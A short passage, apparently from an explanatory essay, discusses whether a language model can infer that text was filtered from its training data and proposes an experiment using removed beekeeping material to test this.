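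A model also can't tell why text was removed just from knowing that it was filtered out. Developers delete text for being repetitive, badly written, private or dangerous. A model that noticed a gap would need evidence that developers disapproved of the missing text, and most such evidence would again come from explicit text.

The main studies of filtering have measured what models know and how they behave, but haven't directly tested whether a model can infer that text was removed. Researchers could test this by training a model on data without a harmless subject, such as beekeeping, and without anything written about data filtering. They could then ask the model which subjects seemed to be missing, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on the full text. To find out whether the model had also learned that the subject was forbidden, they could put a beekeeping manual in the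 prompt and see whether the model was willing to use it.
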